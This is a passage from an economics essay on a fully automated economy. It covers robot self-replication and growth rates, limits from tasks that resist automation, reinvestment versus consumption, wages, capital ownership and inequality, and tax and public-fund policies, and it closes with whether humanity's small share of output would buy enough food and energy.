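The same kind of model can estimate how long the change might take, starting from the present American economy and assuming that people keep consuming as much as they do today. Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy production, probably the best single measure of the economy's physical size, takes 2.4 years to double at emergency hours and 4.3 years at present hours. With construction delays and a realistic rate of saving, 4 to 5 years seems more likely. The next doubling takes only two or three years, because the economy is by then close to the right mix. Converting existing buildings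 would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing.

Better methods could raise the maximum growth rate even without new inventions. Factories and firms now spend a lot on things that exist only for human staff, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Their machines also last longer than a fast-growing economy needs. If output doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a thirty-year machine, so cheaper machines that wore out sooner would make more sense.

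Some old production methods might also return. A steel mill from 1947 needs more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which is an advantage once robot workers are cheap. The maximum growth rate that the American economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since then, because firms have replaced workers with equipment. Together, such changes might allow a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The saving on offices is fairly certain, but the saving from less durable machines depends on engineering that nobody has worked out in detail.

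### Whether doublings could take days

Forethought expects even faster growth eventually, in a three-stage forecast that ends with nanotechnology. For the first stage, it guesses that physical output will rise tenfold, once, as AI coaches workers through phones and cameras, runs firms better and frees office staff for manual jobs. This looks too high because Forethought assumes that better management alone could triple output. American plants near the top of their industry produce only about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and part of that gap comes from location and pricing.

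To estimate how quickly robot factories could reproduce themselves, Forethought compares what manufacturing produces in a year with the value of its physical capital. American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to reproduce itself. Forethought then lowers the estimate to a year or less to account for night shifts and better management. Its page gives both amounts in billions, which must be a slip but doesn't affect the ratio. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) series lists manufacturing's value added in 2022 as $2.67 trillion, and the bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) lists all private nonresidential capital as $33.7 trillion.

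A second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The robots would also have to build new factories, which lengthens the payback time to one or two years, but savings on human staff shorten it to about one year. Forethought instead says "a few years" in one passage of its appendix. The rough agreement with *The AI Industrial Explosion* is less reassuring because Constantin Arnscheidt, who did much of the early work for that series, also helped to suggest Forethought's first method.

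Doublings in days or weeks would come later. In many industries, costs halve after every one to five doublings of total production, and a robot that costs half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times the number built so far and enough for thirty doublings. It bases its upper limit on speed on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

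The extrapolation is hard to trust, since its most favourable version ends with robots that double in number in less than a second. Fruit flies are also a poor comparison, because they feed on sugars and proteins that other organisms have made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the better example of duckweed, a family of floating plants that can double in under 48 hours on little more than light, air and dissolved minerals. But duckweed only makes more of itself, and nobody has shown that something able to build a power station could copy itself nearly as fast.

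Fast doubling would also use up the planet quickly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A hundredfold increase would need less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts, which people might hardly notice. But if energy use kept pace with output, the economy would use all the sunlight that falls on Earth, including what falls on farms and forests, after about thirteen doublings from today, or thirteen years at one doubling a year. Growth would have to stop or move into space well before then to keep the planet habitable for people.

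### Tasks that resist automation

All these estimates assume that machines can do every job in the supply chain. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. In its model, production combines many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the scarcest task limits total output. For example, a hospital with unlimited scanners and one nurse would still treat very few patients.

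Suppose that some tasks account for a share s of all spending, and that AI suddenly does them without limit. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti's preferred value for σ is 0.3. If AI took over all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. This exercise leaves out the displaced workers, who could move into the remaining jobs and raise output further. If 1 per cent of the work still needed people, and they could all do it, the economy could in principle grow a hundredfold before it ran out of workers.

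Jones and Tonetti's full model lets automation spread over time. If AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If every industry improves as fast as computers have, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about half a per cent a year, however good machines become at everything else. The historical figures behind these forecasts are shaky, because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". When they halve its answers, the yearly advantage of machines over workers in private business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, nonetheless reaches the same general conclusion, that the vast majority of these weak links must be removed before growth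 speeds up.

The numbers differ more than the underlying views. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also becomes explosive if machines take over every task. *The AI Industrial Explosion* likewise treats forecasts of slow growth as forecasts that full automation won't happen. They disagree about the last few tasks to be automated. A blogger's reply to Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. After that, the weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour. This forecast depends on robot hardware improving quickly, which Lee doubts.

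Growth also depends on which tasks are hard to automate. Most of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades are services to other people, such as teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport or sitting up with a confused elderly patient. Slow improvement in these services would hold back an economy that existed to serve people. A network of mines and factories wouldn't need them, so it could grow quickly while people still did those jobs. But Jones and Tonetti also mention rewiring a renovated building, and a machine economy would need plenty of work like that. A few such jobs could slow its growth as much as they would slow that of an economy serving people.

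### What human consumption costs

In the steel-and-machines economy, 100 machines produce 40 more each year after replacements. If people take 10 of these as tractors and buses, the stock grows by 30, or three quarters of the maximum. If they take all 40, the stock doesn't grow, and if they take none, it grows at the maximum rate but people have no food. The growth rate is therefore roughly the Von Neumann growth rate multiplied by the share of output, after replacing what wears out, that the economy reinvests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar example, in which factories could double in number every two years but use only 75 per cent of their capacity to do so, and therefore double about every two and a half years.

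The economy therefore grows fastest if people consume none of its output, but it can feed everyone and grow almost as fast. If people took 1 per cent of output, a growth rate of 0.59 would fall to about 0.584, and after ten years the economy would be about 6 per cent smaller than one with no consumers.

Most of the sacrifice comes early, while output is still small. In the model of the American transition, keeping consumption at today's level leaves a little over 60 per cent of output for reinvestment after two years and almost 90 per cent after four. Living standards could hardly rise in the first year, because several industries already supply households with all the output they can spare. If people instead consumed 70 per cent of output, energy production at emergency hours would double in 3.8 years rather than 2.4, not counting construction delays.

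Economists often model the choice of how much to consume by imagining a planner who weighs consumption now against consumption later. In the standard formula, the planner's best growth rate is (r − ρ)/η, where r is the Von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When ρ is small, the planner reinvests about 1/η of output. Most relevant estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, so a patient planner would reinvest between about half of output and nearly all of it. The last row of the table uses an example of this kind, which gives doubling times of 2.2 years at emergency hours and 1.2 years if plants never stop. A serious risk of war or other catastrophe raises ρ, since there is less reason to save for a future that may never arrive.

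Consuming less now can lead to higher consumption within a few years. Suppose the maximum growth rate is 0.6 a year, and one country consumes half its output while another consumes a tenth. People in the second country begin by consuming a fifth as much as people in the first, but they overtake them in under seven years. A planner who cares only about having as many shoes as possible in twenty years should go further, spending most of that time building machines that build machines and switching to shoes near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because the quickest route between two distant towns usually follows the motorway most of the way.

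An expanding machine economy is hard to judge from its early years, because one that will eventually make shoes for everyone could build the same mines and power stations, in the same order, as one that will never make any. People told to wait for consumer goods would have no evidence from the factories themselves that the switch to making them was coming.

### Companies with no human customers

Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* describes an economy that never switches. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because this raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries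 go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and no person wants anything the business does.

In his simplest version, a mining-robot company buys steel and sells robots, while a steel company buys robots and sells steel. They could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. This is the steel-and-machines economy with a separate owner for each half, and it grows at the Von Neumann rate because households consume none of its output. Two real companies would fall far short of closure. A closed loop would have to include most of heavy industry, which is roughly what *The AI Industrial Explosion* models.

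Producers in a self-replicating economy can create demand by buying from each other. One reader of *Ascended Economy?* accepts that robots could replace managers and investors but doubts that anything could replace several billion consumers. In the earlier example, however, every product has a buyer. The mills trade 500 tonnes of steel for 25 machines, the workshops keep the other 25, and each side grows by 40 per cent. National accounts record such purchases as investment, which counts as demand just as spending on groceries does.

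The objection is stronger during the transition. Firms build factories today because they expect customers, and many of them pay out of wages. If wages fell before orders for machinery had grown, shops and car plants could close and investors might lose confidence in everything else. That could delay the expansion by years, but it wouldn't prevent governments or very rich owners from paying for it. The same reader points out that a few million people who owned the first AI systems would still be enormously wealthy. Their spending might keep the economy producing what humans want, though only what those owners want.

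Alexander raises a different objection to his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company exists to serve people, directly or indirectly, unless a closed loop forms by accident. People also funded the first companies, so they should remain the "stockholders of last resort" however many funds and firms later come between. A rich person could pay to set up a loop that served nobody, but Alexander sees no reason why anyone would want to.

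This argument explains where companies come from better than it predicts what they will do later. Alexander worries that each layer might depart slightly from the purpose of the layer beneath it. As a rough illustration, if each of a hundred layers kept 99 per cent of the purpose of the one before, the last would keep about 37 per cent of the original. His example from ordinary business is a plan to spend millions on floating platforms between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in market prices. He also mentions two pricing programs that accidentally drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. That loop did little harm because nobody had to buy the book. A similar loop that controlled mines and power stations could do much more harm before anybody stopped it.

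People might also build a loop on purpose. A government that feared its neighbour might put everything into factories for as long as the neighbour did, and a company might do the same to keep its market share. Alexander imagines an economy so large compared with its few billion consumers that it fetches them glacier water from Pluto. An owner in such an economy who had run out of things to buy might let the machines keep expanding.

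If machines can do every necessary job, an economy can grow without consumers. Human owners have a strong reason to consume some of what it produces, because a person who reinvests everything until death never enjoys any of it. Most would presumably want houses, medicine and holidays at some point, for themselves or their children. But a company, a state or an automated fund doesn't grow old and can put off consumption indefinitely. Owners who do consume may spend only on themselves, and everyone else would then depend on wages or a share in the machines.

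## Wages and ownership when machines can do all the work

Machines have so far raised wages mainly because they need people to run them. A second oven lets a baker make more bread, but a tenth adds almost nothing until the bakery hires somebody to work it. As owners build more machines, they compete for a limited number of workers, so pay rises and each extra machine earns less. If machines need no operators, owners can add more without hiring anyone, so adding machines no longer raises wages in this way.

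How much workers lose depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative prices change. In the standard model,

capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and c is a constant. If σ is below 1, a growing stock of machines lowers capital's share of income. If σ is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, meaning that one can replace the other so well that accumulating it raises its share.

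Suppose that workers start with two thirds of all income, and that the stock of machines then grows a hundredfold while the workers and the technology stay the same. The model gives these results:

| σ | Output | Wages | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high | 99.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 67% |
| 2 | 16 times | 4 times | 17% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 times | unchanged | 2% |

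Workers' share of income collapses when machines are good substitutes for them. Wages still rise fourfold when the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines (σ) is 2, and they stay the same when machines are perfect substitutes. More of the same machines would therefore not make workers poorer, but wages fall when new machines can do a job for less than people now earn for it.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, has probably been below 1 in the past. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarcer input.

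### The wage ceiling

If a robot can do a job as well as a person, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than the robot costs. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect workers in fully automatable jobs to earn exactly what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. The pay of people whose tasks are essential and hard to automate would probably rise a great deal.

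Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives the usual way to calculate what a machine costs to rent. Its owner has to recover the return that the money could have earned elsewhere, the wear on the machine, and the fall in its resale value as better models appear. The last two together are depreciation. For the $30,000 robot body in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with a return of 5 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year:

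hourly cost = price × (return + depreciation) / hours worked in a year

= $30,000 × (0.05 + 0.15) / 8,760 ≈ $0.70

In an economy that reinvests everything, the return on capital equals the growth rate, which could be 59 per cent for American industry at emergency hours. A $30,000 robot would then cost 74 per cent of its price each year, or about $2.50 an hour over the year's 8,760 hours. Fast growth raises this ceiling on wages because the owner could use the robot to build more robots instead.

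These figures assume that the robot does as much in an hour as a person, works every hour of the year, and is available to anyone who will pay. They leave out repairs, electricity and computing, and computing could easily cost more than the body. A robot that worked only a normal 2,080-hour year would cost $2.90 an hour at the lower return and $10.70 at the higher one. If it wore out within a year, as Timothy B. Lee's worries about elbow motors suggest it might, it would cost $3.60 an hour even at the lower return and working every hour of the year.

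Actual wages could be below the ceiling if many people competed for few jobs, or above it where customers insisted on a human. The purchasing power of these wages is also uncertain, since cheap robots should make many goods cheaper. But a full-time worker earning $0.70 an hour would need about 21 years to earn the price of one robot, even without spending anything on food or rent.

### Who would own the machines

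The French economist Thomas Piketty claims that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute a great deal, because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. In their essay, Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past, because the savings of the rich also raised wages, but they expect him to be right once machines can do all the work.

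The argument starts from the premise that capital's share of income will rise towards 100 per cent once machines can do all the work. On this view, that would happen even if some jobs remained, as long as every product had a machine-made version that customers considered a fairly close substitute for the human one. Some people will still pay to watch human footballers, but labour would keep a large share only if customers moved more and more of their spending to such things as everything else became cheap. The argument is perhaps most doubtful in assuming that they won't, since rich people already spend a lot on other people's attention.

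If income comes from capital, it will be distributed as wealth is, and wealth is much less equal than income is now. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

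Even 0.75 may be too low for an automated economy, because ordinary families hold little of their wealth in assets used for production. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, typically their own homes, which do not help make robots. Company shares are more useful to own, but the richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shares at well over 0.9, compared with a record high for income in any country of 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

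The gap would also tend to widen. Suppose two families start with the same wealth and earn 50 per cent a year on it. One reinvests half its income and the other reinvests nine tenths. After twenty years the second family is about 19 times as rich as the first. Today, the thriftier family's saving would also push up the other's wages, but this no longer happens when production no longer needs workers.

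Better returns for large investors would have the same effect as higher saving. They can buy into young private companies that small savers can't, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. New entrepreneurs now break up old fortunes to some extent, but in an automated economy their work would be done by software that somebody already owned. A family that spent its inheritance would have almost no way to earn it back.

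The same problem arises between countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. If machines don't need workers, a large and underemployed population no longer attracts investment, and each country's income stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

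Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

### Whether workers' share would fall to nothing

The economist Albrecht agrees that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but that share might rise to 70 or 80 per cent and stay there, with labour earning the rest. He argues that it can reach 100 per cent only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or the stock of capital grows without limit.

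Growth can continue without limit only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its depreciation and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year and that savers might want another 3 per cent. Each new machine would then have to earn 33 per cent of its price every year, however many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, people would stop adding to the stock of machines.

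A self-replicating economy would easily meet this condition at first, because the estimate of 59 per cent already allows for replacing worn equipment. It could not do so forever on one planet, because land, ores and sunlight would eventually run short. Those shortages would benefit the owners of land and mines, but workers would gain only if labour were scarce too. Albrecht's objection is therefore much stronger for an economy that still needs people for some tasks than for one with full closure.

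He also argues that rapid progress makes capital harder to accumulate, because each new model makes the previous one obsolete and the owner of the old one has to recover the loss. This raises the wage ceiling, but not for long. Suppose that the price of robots falls by 30 per cent a year, that they lose a further 10 per cent to wear, and that investors want a 5 per cent return. A $30,000 robot then has to earn about $1.44 an hour in its first year. Because new robots keep getting cheaper, the same work costs about $1.01 an hour a year later and 24 cents after five years.

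Wages can rise even when labour's share of output falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, point out that the average wage is output per hour multiplied by labour's share. If automation cuts that share from 60 to 54 per cent but raises output per hour by 20 per cent, wages rise by 8 per cent. They estimate that in all 12 rich countries they studied, labour's share is above the level that would be best for wages. They attribute about 16 per cent of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in labour's share.

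Those estimates are shaky, partly because they depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. Their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. For $250 of capital, the logarithm is about 5.5 when measured in dollars but about −1.4 when measured in thousands of dollars. With the same coefficients, the second value would imply that a falling share lowers wages. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and say that wages would fall if companies raised their share through market power instead. The general point still holds, as the table with different values of σ shows, but it applies to a world where people still have work that machines can't do more cheaply.

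### Two simulated economies

Researchers have begun to simulate the effects of taxes and wider ownership during the transition to full automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) follows 2,000 simulated households for 600 periods as machines' share of tasks rises from 50 to about 95 per cent. Some households persistently earn better returns than others. With no government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. A 30 per cent income tax that funds a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, whereas a 2 per cent wealth tax lowers it to 0.15. A 1 per cent wealth tax achieves most of this reduction, and rates above 2 per cent mainly push wealth abroad.

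The wealth tax probably works better in the simulation than it would in practice. The simulated government collects part of the tax in shares at their book value, without causing share prices to fall, and Wossnig calls the results an upper bound. The government also gradually acquires a majority of the shares, which the Gini coefficient for households does not measure. Households become more equal partly because the state becomes the largest owner, so a great deal then depends on who controls the state.

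Public ownership did not make a basic income affordable. Wossnig tested both state ownership and a citizens' fund, each with a 15 per cent income tax, a basic income and running costs of 10 per cent of output. In both cases the government's debts grew to about 420 times a year's output. The cause was ordinary, in that the government had promised more than its taxes and dividends could cover, though no lender would let a real government borrow that much.

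The simulation also separates countries that own AI companies from those that pay foreign ones. In a country that pays about 13 per cent of its output in licence fees, the foreign owner uses the money to buy local shares and ends up with about 70 per cent of the country's capital. A 15 per cent tax on income from robots reduces this only to 64 per cent, because most of the profit does not come from robots. A 30 per cent tax on the fees as they leave the country, with the revenue shared among residents, reduces it to 40 per cent. Wossnig chose the size of the fee rather than estimating it, and in this version the foreign owner can spend its income only on local assets, which exaggerates how much of the country's capital it acquires.

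*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households with different skills and savings, and compares the long-run economy with and without automation. In a pessimistic scenario, automation makes old equipment obsolete and moves people into low-skilled work. Output falls by 22 per cent and consumption by 51 per cent. In an optimistic scenario, output rises by 44 per cent and consumption by 18 per cent, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 per cent less than they would without automation.

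A tax high enough to prevent automation would therefore raise consumption in the pessimistic scenario and lower it in the optimistic one. Bayraktar picked the parameters to illustrate the two cases, so a government can't use the model to determine which one it faces.

In the pessimistic scenario, raising domestic households' share of automation profits from zero to 60 per cent increases total consumption by only about 1.5 per cent, because the profits go to people in proportion to the wealth they already have. Domestic ownership of robots can therefore do little for citizens who own none. A tax whose revenue goes mainly to poor households gives the poorest low-skilled households more than twice as much as equal payments to everyone would.

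Both simulations keep some work for people, so they are better guides to the transition than to an economy with full closure.

### Taxes on capital and on consumption

Albrecht thinks a capital tax would hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 5 per cent after tax. With a 50 per cent tax, an investment has to earn 10 per cent before tax, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned 6 or 8 per cent. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax shrinks the stock of machines. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital to another country, but they could still spend their money rather than invest it.

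This argument is sound while machines make workers more productive, but it changes once a robot can do the whole job. The worker then competes with the robot, and a tax on robots protects him a little. If the tax raises the required return from 5 to 10 per cent, the robot in the earlier example costs $0.86 an hour instead of $0.70, and the worker can charge up to $0.86. Landowners, who would have gained from plentiful robots, bear more of the cost of the tax. For somebody with no job, how the government uses the revenue matters much more than the wage.

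*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a tax taking the same share of all profits doesn't change a firm's choice between workers and machines. If a robot brings in $100 of profit and a worker $80, a 25 per cent tax leaves $75 and $60, so the firm still picks the robot. A fixed charge of $30 on each robot would reverse the choice.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prefer to tax consumption while people still consume most of what the economy makes. A constant tax rate gives owners no reason to spend their money sooner, so the tax doesn't discourage investment. It has the same effect as taking part of everyone's initial wealth, but doesn't look like confiscation. In their model of an economy without labour, a very high consumption tax with equal payments to everyone can make consumption nearly equal without slowing growth. They accept that evasion would limit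 the rate in practice, and that some tax on capital would then be worthwhile.

Companies, states and automated funds that can put off consumption indefinitely would pay no consumption tax, however large they became. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider taxing capital itself in an economy where AI systems, or owners who already have everything they want, reinvest most of the output. They compare the tax to a harvest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or around 4 per cent. With different assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses value, it could be 11 per cent.

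Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on the use of AI software to raise less and less revenue, because software will become abundant while chips and robots remain scarce. They think permits to build robots and computers would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, since a company would have to buy the permits before building anything.

### Public funds and grants of shares

A government can also make people owners by setting up a public fund that holds shares on everyone's behalf and pays dividends, or by granting each person their own stake, which economists call universal basic capital. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays citizens a dividend from the state's mineral wealth, as a working example of a public fund.

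A simple economy illustrates the difference between these policies. Suppose a few people own machines worth 1,000 units, which earn 50 per cent a year after the cost of replacing worn-out machines. The owners reinvest everything they can. Everybody else owns nothing and consumes whatever they receive.

| Policy | Paid to everyone else in year 1 | Paid in year 11 | Value of all machines after 10 years |
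|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 57,700 |
| 20% tax on income from capital | 100 | 2,890 | 28,900 |
| 4% yearly tax on the machines themselves | 60 | 2,300 | 38,300 |
| Public fund with 20% of the shares, spending a fifth of its income | 20 | 580 | 51,900 |
| Public fund with 20% of the shares, spending all its income | 100 | 100 | 46,300 |

The income tax pays people the most because it also takes a share of every machine the owners add later. But it leaves the economy half as large as it would otherwise be, entirely because people consume what they receive. The loss would be greater if the tax also led owners to save less or move away. A consumption tax would raise nothing here, since the owners consume nothing.

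The public fund slows growth less but gives people less over time. If it spends all its income, it never grows, and its share of the machines falls from 20 per cent to 0.4 per cent in ten years. Even if it reinvests four fifths, its share falls to 11 per cent. Trammell and Patel's point about saving applies to the public too, since an owner who lives on dividends falls behind one who can reinvest them.

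Granting shares to individuals works the same way if they spend their dividends, but works less well if they sell the shares. Someone who sells her shares to pay a debt loses the dividends and has no wages to buy the shares back. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that people must not be able to transfer these shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on how fast people can spend their wealth might also be necessary. Such rules would protect people from poverty later but take away some of their freedom now, including the freedom to draw on their wealth to pay for an operation.

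According to Growiec and colleagues, one advantage of universal basic capital is that people's income automatically keeps pace with the capital stock. The example shows that this isn't automatic if people need to live on the income. Their claims keep pace only if they reinvest as much as the other owners do or receive new shares every year. A law that gave the public a fifth of all new shares would achieve this, but it would be much like a permanent tax on the other owners.

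If the government funds an early grant by taking a share of existing companies once, future investment does not become less profitable unless owners expect the government to do it again. Korinek and Lockwood also value public funds and grants as insurance, because the shares become valuable if machines replace most workers, which is when wages disappear. If that never happens, the shares may disappoint, but people still have their wages. A tax can start later, but by then its opponents may be much richer. Whether people could keep either kind of income is a separate question.

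A public fund is also harder to escape than a tax, because it can buy shares in the companies that leave. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If he puts all new investment in the other country, he needs around a decade to have twice as much capital there when returns are 5 per cent, but at most a year when they are 100 per cent. A robot factory that doesn't depend on local workers can go almost anywhere, and a country that attracted most of the factories might soon be too powerful for others to punish.

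But a fund first has to get the shares. Norway bought shares in foreign companies with its oil revenue, and the United States could require its own AI companies to hand over some of theirs. A poor country with no such companies and little money to invest can do neither. Its people would have to rely on payments from the countries where the owners live, or on a world tax that shares the revenue across borders, which Trammell and Patel regard as utopian.

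## Whether a small share of a very large output is enough

If output grew a thousandfold while one person's share shrank to a hundredth of its former size, she would still have ten times as much as before. This is the main reason for optimism about an economy that people no longer run, since physical humans could own a tiny share of it and live very well.

### Plenty for people, subsistence for machines

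Robin Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan almost completely agreed on this question in a conversation Caplan described on Econlib (2011). Hanson thought the few remaining biological humans might well keep a high standard of living, while most of humanity's machine descendants would consume little more than they needed to keep running. Caplan summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make resources more plentiful, while Thomas Malthus argued that populations grow until people have barely enough to live on.

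Hanson's machines are uploaded human minds, whose rapid copying would drive down wages. On The Jim Rutt Show, he explains that humans would also lose their jobs, but would own land, companies and a great many machines.

Hanson and Caplan argued about the details in 2016, after Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book on uploaded minds. Hanson had described humans as marginal, retired far from the machines' cities. Caplan objected on Econlib that people who own most of the wealth are not marginal. In a follow-up there, he asked whether anyone should pity the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars. Hanson was more cautious, saying that humans could own most of the machine world "for a while" and that a comfortable retirement was only a reasonable hope.

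ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* rewrites the slogan as plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. This is more accurate, because a person without property would be in the same position as the robots, except that she would cost more to keep alive. The optimistic argument therefore works only if everyone has some share, either through ownership or government payments.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman expects governments to provide people with a share of output. He points out that governments already redistribute a significant part of output, and that some spend about half of their country's total. If they keep doing so while output grows a hundredfold, people will be about a hundred times richer on average. His interviewer suggests that 1 per cent of world output might be enough for everyone to live in luxury. After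 thousandfold growth, 1 per cent would be ten times what the world produces today.

### What a small share can buy

These sums assume that people could turn output into whatever they need, which Pueyo (2018) doubts in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. If most of the growth is in computing, while food production still competes with other uses for limited land, food prices might rise so far that a tiny share of an enormous output would buy very little food. Most people might then not survive. Pueyo compares this to the role of biofuels in recent famines.

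Suppose everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of food rises twentyfold and other prices stay the same. Three households each start with $100 a week and want to keep eating what they eat now.

| Share of income spent on food at first | Food bill before | Food bill after | Left for other things before | Left for other things after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $200 | $90 | $800 |
| 30% | $30 | $600 | $70 | $400 |
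| 60% | $60 | $1,200 | $40 | $200 short |

All three incomes now buy half as much food as before. The first two households are still much better off, because they have more money left for everything else. The third can no longer afford its old diet, although official statistics would show its income growing as fast as the others'. The same is true of any household that used to spend more than half its income on food, which today would be a very poor one.

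A reader of Caplan's 2016 post proposed measuring economic growth by how much food output could buy. World output per person is now about 5.5 times the cost of the cheapest complete diet. If it were 40 to 50 times that cost in a century, growth by this measure would be about eightfold, however cheap other goods, such as robot butlers, had become. The measure leaves out much of what makes people better off, but it is a good test of whether they can afford to stay alive.

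Shulman also expects food to become more expensive relative to skilled mental work. If energy becomes a thousand times more plentiful and skilled mental work millions of times more plentiful, the price of toast has to rise enormously relative to that of a lawyer's time. That alone harms nobody, since toast could cost the same fraction of an income as before while legal advice became almost free. People would go hungry only if somebody else wanted the land and energy used to make toast and could pay more for them.

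In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, Patel observes that people stop buying food once they have eaten enough, whereas demand for computing may have no such limit. An H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though the world has far more chips and better ones. If demand for computing keeps growing like this, the companies that own the machines will still be bidding for sites and power long after everyone has enough to eat.

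Growth does not help people compete with machine owners for land, because the amount of land stays the same. Suppose that people receive 0.1 per cent of all income, and that rent on land makes up 5 per cent, roughly the share that natural resources earn today. If people spent all their income on land, they could rent 2 per cent of it by value. If competition between machine owners pushed rent up to half of all income, people could rent only 0.2 per cent. These figures are the same whether output has grown tenfold or a millionfold. By comparison, farming now uses more than a third of the world's land.

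This is a stronger objection than Pueyo's remark about prices may suggest, but it has limits. The best sites for machines are not always the best sites for farms. Solar panels work well in deserts where little grows, and land far from the machines' cities might stay cheap. Factories might also be able to make food from electricity, without fields, though people would still need somewhere to live. Most importantly, the objection applies to people who have to rent. Someone who owns her house and the field that feeds her doesn't have to outbid anybody, unless she owes a land tax based on the site's value as a data centre.

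### How much energy people need

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts). People now use about 20 terawatts for all purposes, including heating, transport and industry, or 2,500 watts per person. Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 8,500 times what people use.

Shulman estimates that if people and machines harvested 5 or 10 per cent of this sunlight, they would have about a million watts per person. If computers and robots were as efficient as human bodies, that power could run 50,000 artificial minds or 10,000 robots per person. People could keep their present 2,500 watts each even if machines used 99.75 per cent of the total.

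Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives humans 0.01 per cent of resources. If the machine economy stayed on Earth and had a million watts for each person, that share would come to 100 watts each. A human body uses that much, so nothing would be left for cooking, heating or the sunlight that crops fail to turn into food, and people would starve. The same share of the whole solar system's energy would be generous.

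### Waste heat

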